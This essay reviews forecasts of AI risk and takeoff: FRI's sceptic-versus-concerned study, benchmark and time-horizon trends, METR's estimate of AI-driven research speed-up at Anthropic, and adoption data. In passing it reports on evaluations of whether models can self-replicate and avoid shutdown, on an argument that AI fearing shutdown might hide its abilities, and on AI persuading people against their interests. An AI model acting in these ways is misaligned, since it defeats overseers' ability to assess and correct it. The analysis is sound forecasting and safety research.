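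The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of this small convergence came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which came out just before the project began. These three might have lowered their forecasts even without talking to the sceptics.

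Other adversarial collaborations rarely end with a clear winner either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 of them. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Most said they understood the problem better afterwards. The survey covered only people who had finished their projects, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

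### The best shared crux

The crux that did most to bring the two groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. One of the two versions of this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was the strongest for more than seven.

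Rosenberg and colleagues work through the score for one typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
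| Forecast of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined probability for the crux is 22.2%. With that weighting, FRI's logarithmic measure of their disagreement falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point.

Blake's view hardly changes whatever the answer is. The gap changes because Yael's view does, and it narrows only if the evaluator does not find the abilities, which Yael thinks less likely than Blake does. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability that the evaluator will find them, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. The expected convergence therefore comes largely from Blake's belief that Yael will turn out to have worried too much.

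The group medians show the same pattern. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an evaluator found these abilities, but gave that finding a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 25%. FRI calculated how much each group expected the other to learn by combining one group's probability for the crux with how far the other group would change its forecasts. By this measure, the concerned participants expected the sceptics to learn about 120 times as much from the question as the sceptics expected to. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for bets where the two figures are this far apart.

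Some people in the concerned group thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time.

### Questions that would change few minds

The table shows some of the other results. All the figures are medians, and the shares are percentages of the maximum possible score.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Probability: concerned / sceptics | Share of VOI: concerned / sceptics | Share of VOD |
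|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 0.40% / 0.03% | 1.58% |
| The computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 0.06% / 0.00% | 1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
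| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.09% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% / 70% | 0.48% / 0.00% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0.00% | −1.64% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 8.93% / 0.02% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0.00% | −10.33% |

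Faster US growth had no value as a crux for the median participant in either group, even though people often argue about AI's near-term economic effects. Many participants didn't see a clear link between growth and catastrophe. Many also thought 4% growth would not be very surprising, because the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The question's wording may partly explain the result, since a question about revenue from deep learning had the third-highest VOI of all the questions compared in the study by McCaslin and colleagues.

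Many milestones in AI ability also scored low, and one of them now appears to have happened. The question about mathematics covered the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both. Its proof with Claude in November 2026 seems to qualify, although under the rules a panel decides whether prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, so it favours the median sceptic's forecast by 20 to 10, or one bit. But it should change hardly anyone's mind about catastrophe. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a proof and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so if anything that group expected to be slightly less worried after a proof.

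Most of the other questions stay open until 2030.

The most divisive question was whether three of five alignment researchers, among them Christiano, would halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Riley, a concerned participant whose own estimate was 30%, would have halved it if they did and raised it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who had put the chance at 0.0000001%, would have kept that estimate either way, and thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds. The pair should therefore expect to end up about 33 percentage points apart instead of 30.

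### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree: they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things to happen in the longer run, or they disagreed about something more basic than AI.

The evidence against a simple lack of engagement seems moderate, though the study calls it "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. The participants put in 25 to 100 hours each, and at the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other side. However, some still complained that the others had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

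Different expectations for 2030 explained only a small part of the gap, and no single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of it. But FRI did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might account for much more of the gap. Someone with a low forecast must also consider a large rise unlikely. If their forecast is 0.1%, they cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to it ever rising above 1%, because their average future forecast would then exceed 0.1%.

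FRI found more support for the idea that the groups disagreed about the long run, especially about when things would happen. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. For the same outcomes before 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%.

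The sceptics' reasons for expecting a delay are close to the continuity view. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, and they expected robotics to progress slowly and adoption to be slow. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The evidence for a deeper disagreement comes mostly from how the participants argued. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

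Each group's most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI thinks participants reasoned that if people they trusted had changed their minds by then, there would probably be new evidence that would convince them too. They did not trust the other group's experts as much. A difference in worldview could explain this, but FRI did not test that explanation directly and says a detailed analysis was beyond the project.

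### Whether people know what would change their minds

FRI picked the participants because they disagreed, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show what experts or superforecasters in general believe. People in the middle might also have found quite different questions useful. The choice makes sense for studying why a strong disagreement persists, but with only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking of questions is due to chance. FRI checked this by drawing thousands of simulated groups from the real participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

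More seriously, VOI and VOD depend on people's predictions about their own future beliefs, which may be poor. FRI asked about the two escalating AI disasters twice. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if the disasters happened. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

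Concerned participants had often said that particular new policies would hardly change their views, but within two months three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political response to GPT-4. They may have meant only that the specific policies on FRI's list would matter little. Still, these revisions are another reason to be cautious about people's predictions of what would change their minds.

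People can also read the same question differently. A sceptic who hears that an AI has resisted shutdown may picture a harmless technicality, while a concerned participant pictures a machine defying a government. They would then predict very different changes of mind, even if they would react identically to the same event. FRI thinks most participants took account of everything else an event would imply about the world, but others may have considered the event on its own.

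Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on how they will update, with scorecards giving them a reason to keep their word. This would help with people who go back on their predictions about how they would update, but not with people who sincerely misjudged this. In 2030 FRI could ask its participants for new forecasts and check how many had updated as they said they would.

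CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability hides. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Calculating VOI requires a single probability, so someone who has only a range will get a range of scores. For a sceptic whose forecast could as easily be 0.01% as 0.1%, a calculated VOI is much less exact than it looks.

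### Changing the question at the end

FRI's scores have one main limitation in the dispute between the discontinuity and continuity views, which is that FRI asked about catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to transform the world within a few years and still think it will be safe, or expect slow change that ends badly. A score applies only to the long-term question used to calculate it. Participants found US growth of 4% a year almost uninformative about catastrophe, but it might be quite informative about whether AI is starting to speed up the economy.

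The question about world output growing by more than 15% in a year is much closer to the discontinuity view. The concerned group put the chance at 43% and the sceptics at 2%, a wider gap than on catastrophe. The lowest answer in the concerned group was 15%, above the sceptics' highest of 11.2%. As a crux for catastrophe, the question pushed people apart because they disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had powerful AI under control, and others as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. This disagreement doesn't matter if growth itself is the outcome being predicted.

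Suppose that Dana and Colin, the imaginary holders of the two views, adopt the groups' medians of 43% and 2% for this growth. Their crux is whether an independent evaluator will find by the end of 2027 that AI has tripled the speed of research at a leading AI company. The remaining numbers are invented. Dana gives this a 40% chance, and would move to 70% if it happens and 25% if it doesn't. Colin gives it 5%, and would move to 12% or about 1.5%. Their combined probability for the crux is 15.8%, and the gap of 41 points shrinks on average to

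0.158 × 58 + 0.842 × 23.5 = 29

The VOD is 41% of the maximum, about eight times the share that FRI found for its best shared crux. The score is high because Dana and Colin disagree sharply about what will happen by 2027 and Dana would lower her forecast a lot if she is wrong. If she lowered it only to 40%, perhaps because she would still expect the acceleration, but a few years later, the score would fall to about 10%.

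## Indicators of AI ability and of the speed of AI research

In the imaginary example, Dana and Colin's crux was the speed of research at a leading AI company, which outsiders can rarely measure. Most published evidence is instead about how well AI does on tests.

### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. AI has already reached the top of many of them. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Both camps expected results like this, so the scores hardly change the odds that either camp is right.

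Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a breakthrough should count against their view, but they think some tests could give a warning. AI as Normal Technology describes plans to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The expanded leaderboard would show when agents had crossed the thresholds of ability needed for large effects in particular fields. They think that crossing a threshold would not always be enough to cause those effects, but that it would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

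Tests taken from real jobs distinguish the views a little better, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect a wider gap between benchmark scores and useful work than the AI 2027 team does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate those jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a similar test on newer models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

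METR found the same weakness in tasks closer to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

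This fits the continuity view, but it also fits at least one version of the rival forecast. Steve Newman (2025) sketched the fastest path to transformative AI that he found believable in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* It includes a period in which AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still poor at tasks like setting a research agenda. Finding this gap in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence for either side. The two sides disagree more about how long it will last.

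### The Epoch index and the time horizon

Single benchmarks soon stop being useful, so researchers combine them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that record a week later.

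A jump of that size is hard to interpret because the scores change as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI later gave them 169 and 166. Those revisions equal about two months of progress.

METR's time horizon usually means the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes in half of attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version for 80% success. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to just over 12 hours. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

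The trend depends on where it starts:

| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the new set gave 131 days, though most of the AI models were the same. By March 2026, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative (Clark 2026, *Import AI 448*). METR's November update added far longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

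The discontinuity view predicts an upward bend on either measure once AI speeds up its own development, but such a bend can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which people invented. A new method of that kind can speed up progress even if AI isn't speeding up AI research.

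The essay *METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation for the faster trend. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. They could keep increasing it this quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets, so the essay predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027. If this temporary rise in spending caused the speedup, it should fade when spending levels off, whereas a speedup caused by feedback should continue.

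Even a lasting bend in a trend may depend on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. One more point on a benchmark could require a small improvement or a huge one. Test scores can rank models, but they can't show how much better one model is than another, which we would need to know to claim that progress is accelerating. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know what time horizon would correspond to AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would.

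These measures can still count against an extreme forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. That did not happen; METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, which came out that month, is about three and a half hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than it had been historically.

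The sharpest criticism of the time horizon concerns work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with new figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff actually give to AI. Extrapolating METR's measure with the Epoch index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies

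26.7 hours ÷ 133 = 12 minutes

at OpenAI, and about 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched the comparison to the models the two companies had measured, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, still very large.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This slow growth is better evidence for the continuity view than the horizon's low level, since the views differ about growth. But staff may give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and it may be ahead of both companies.

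### Newman's signs of a fast path

Newman wrote down his signs in January 2025, which makes them a useful test nearly two years later. He defined AGI as AI that could replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI has changed the world by 2035 about as much as smartphones did. Even in his fast scenario, AGI is unlikely to arrive before the end of 2028. In that scenario, he expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

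One sign was that people would use AI for increasingly long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Another sign was that a larger model would improve in many areas at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that publicly released models could be read as showing a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos.

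| Sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained progress in reasoning, with superhuman scores on very hard tests | Yes. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath. |
| The same training works where answers aren't clearly right or wrong | Partly. METR still finds AI weaker at judgement. |
| AI does work that depends on a company's own documents and aims | Not reliably. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. |
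| People use AI for progressively longer tasks | Yes, at least inside AI companies. |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once | Probably, with Mythos. |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | So far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, about 93% of it from data centres, doubled in a year, Xinhua reported in November. |
| A breakthrough every year as important as reasoning models | Unclear. Better results don't reveal whether a new technique produced them. |

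Newman also looked for resistance to tricks and scams and for adoption well beyond early enthusiasts. His list as a whole now fits the fast path better than the slow one, in which agents are still disappointing well past 2030. The exceptions are judgement and messy work, where he thought the fast path would need breakthroughs he could not describe.

These signs affect forecasts of when AI will reach human level much more than forecasts of takeoff. Someone who expects AI to reach human level in 2045 and then take off explosively would have predicted few of them by 2026, and so would be counted wrong despite holding an extreme form of the discontinuity view. Narayanan and Kapoor could see every ability on the list arrive early and still expect people to take decades to put AI to use. Most of the signs provide little evidence about how AI will affect the pace of research once it can do the research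 itself.

### What the continuity camp said would not happen

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about the limits of AI. They predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

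Narayanan and Kapoor reason that forecasting is unlike chess, where more computing power gives a decisive advantage. Much of what decides an election can't be predicted from any available data, so good forecasters are already close to the smallest possible error. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of their biology. Better AI will therefore often improve the human team's forecasts too, which makes the prediction harder to test. A human team that could consult the rival AI could almost always match it, so the comparison is fair only if the team's tools stay as simple as the prediction specifies.

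FRI runs a continuing forecasting contest called ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average error of 0.081 on its scale, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. FRI extended the trend and projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The prediction is that AI will not be meaningfully better, so catching up would not refute it. The contest also includes many questions about topics like share prices and the weather, so a model that leads overall might not lead in geopolitics.

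*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came close to directly testing the prediction about persuasion. People took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more successful than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, and it is much easier to change someone's quiz answer than to talk them out of their savings.

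Persuasion matters to the larger dispute because the AI 2027 team thinks superintelligent AI could persuade officials to remove obstacles to its use. An AI that clearly outdid trained persuaders would make this more plausible. An AI that beat human forecasters would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged human limits, but it would be little evidence about the speed of change.

Narayanan has also said that a general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment. With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the best models still fall below Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Narayanan could reasonably say that the assistant has not arrived, and someone else could cite the programming to say that it has, because "working" has no agreed definition here.

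### More code and faster progress

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI is speeding up AI research, though he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could find out. This speedup is the indicator closest to the disputed mechanism. It is also easy to exaggerate, because people measure it in three different ways: by how much code researchers produce, how much research each of them completes, and how fast AI improves.

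Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on writing code, 30 on choosing ideas and interpreting results, and 40 on waiting for experiments. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up a share p of a job by a factor s:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s) = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37

The project now takes 73 days, so writing code ten times as fast yields 37% more research in the same time. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and more computing power supplies the rest, AI overall improves only about 18% faster. Even instantaneous coding would raise the 37% gain to only 43%. If all the human work were instantaneous, research would be 2.5 times as fast as it was originally, and its speed would then depend on how long the experiments take.

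The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They may instead choose projects that need more code and fewer long experiments, which would increase the gain. Still, the calculation shows why a company's claim that AI writes most of its code is weak evidence of how fast the company is progressing. OpenAI likewise says of its own figures that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

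To measure AI's effect on individual programmers, METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025. They supplied 246 tasks from open software projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. According to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. When METR gave some of the tasks to an AI agent alone, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

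METR's larger second trial, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI now saves developers time, unlike the first. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions other methods of measuring the effect, such as automatically analysing records of what coding agents do.

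Neither trial is strong evidence for one view over the other, since both views allow for programmers becoming somewhat faster. The first trial is most useful as a warning about surveys. Developers can believe they are 20% faster when they are slower, so staff at an AI company may also misjudge how much their tools help them.

### The speed-up at one company

The most direct evidence on research speed comes from METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

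Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On this index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic fits its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

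METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, applied to the extra 0.9, gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

which agrees with the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. Their figure is therefore a reading of METR's estimates and not a second measurement. They calculate that it is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, though it thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

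A 1.7-fold or twofold speed-up sounds modest next to claims about code, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through Amdahl's problem in reverse to show how much it would require. She starts from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Computing power supplies part of the progress and did not speed up, so software has to make up the difference. If software normally supplies half, it must go from 0.5 to 1.5 units, a threefold increase. If it supplies two thirds, a 2.5-fold increase is enough. Allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, she uses a range of two to three.
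2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by between 2² and 3², or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

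Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, though METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on what staff report. Her estimate is far above Newman's slow scenario, in which AI only doubles the speed of researchers looking for new breakthroughs.

The two calculations make different assumptions about bottlenecks. In the 100-day project, research could never go more than 2.5 times as fast, however good AI became. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in labour makes software progress ten times as fast, because better thinking gets more out of each experiment. Colin's view is close to the first calculation and Dana's to the second. If software progress at Anthropic is already 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, fixed waits can't have taken up more than about 33% to 40% of the old research time.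 If it later reached five times the old pace, that limit would fall to 20%.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

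One year of faster progress could still be a single step up rather than the start of a feedback loop. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step, because the scores keep rising faster when those models are included. Further readings would be a better test. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2-fold for May 2026 and 1.7-fold for November, so the excess over normal speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor again, the speed-up would reach about 3.5 by May 2027, whereas after a single step it would stay near 1.7. Both starting figures are too uncertain for this to be a forecast, but Dana and Colin would expect clearly different readings.

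Even the higher reading would not settle the question for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think the obstacles outside AI companies would remain. But it would count against any version of the continuity view in which the need to run experiments and a shortage of good ideas keep research from accelerating much. This indicator distinguishes the two views better than any other indicator of AI's abilities.

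### Private evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised such redactions.

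The secrecy makes even a written threshold hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

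Companies could publish much more without giving away their methods. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises what Cotra would like to see. Companies would report their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, so that they could not hide a large advance until they released a product. They would also report the share of code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is more informative than the share of code AI writes, because it shows how often code changes with little human involvement. Cotra also wants companies to run randomised trials of their own tools.

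daily.dev's *Import AI 448* describes a longer list of 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research, proposed by researchers at Oxford and GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) already tracks how much staff use agents, what that use costs compared with human labour, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index. With figures for all of these over the same months, an outsider could see whether more code was leading to better models.

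A company that fears helping its rivals could instead give its figures to a third party, which would publish an industry average. Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess whose figures were whose. A government agency could also collect the data confidentially, as central banks do from other banks. She prefers publication, because researchers are still working out which measures matter and a small agency might misread them. If the agency did see an acceleration, it would also have to persuade the public to act on evidence nobody else could examine.

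## Indicators from adoption, jobs and economic growth

Figures on jobs, output and the use of AI are mostly public, unlike the research records of AI companies. They matter most for testing the continuity view, which holds that AI changes the world only as fast as people put it to use. A sharp rise in economic growth soon after AI gained some new ability would be strong evidence against that view.

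Most people who hold the discontinuity view expect the first large changes to happen inside AI companies, where they would hardly affect gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting little economic warning include regulation and the chance that an AI that feared being switched off might hide its abilities. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should not define timelines or takeoff by economic growth.

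Some forecasts of a break included early economic effects. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the American economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5% a year. On his theory, growth should have risen from about 2002. It has mostly stayed below 3.5% since, which is evidence against his version of the view.

### What slows each stage

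Each of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages needs a different kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides match each stage with a measure and the factors that limit that stage's speed.

| Stage | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable, and the last details take longest |
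| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to agree. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck. Earlier software has already made the easy improvements, and regulation or some other outside limit still slows the bottleneck itself. In law and some other competitive fields, people may use the time they save to compete harder. For example, lawyers on both sides of a case may write more without helping the court reach a better or faster judgment.

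### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

The two camps disagree even about the present. According to the AI Futures Project, AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a chatbot costs almost nothing to try, whereas a computer was expensive. Although 40% of adults used AI, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In his slides, Narayanan puts the resulting gain in output per hour at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people produced about 25% more per hour when using AI.

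They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

Each camp cites a survey of doctors that supports its view. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association, which found that about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the gap must come from differences in what the surveys asked, so any forecast about adoption has to define exactly what counts as use.

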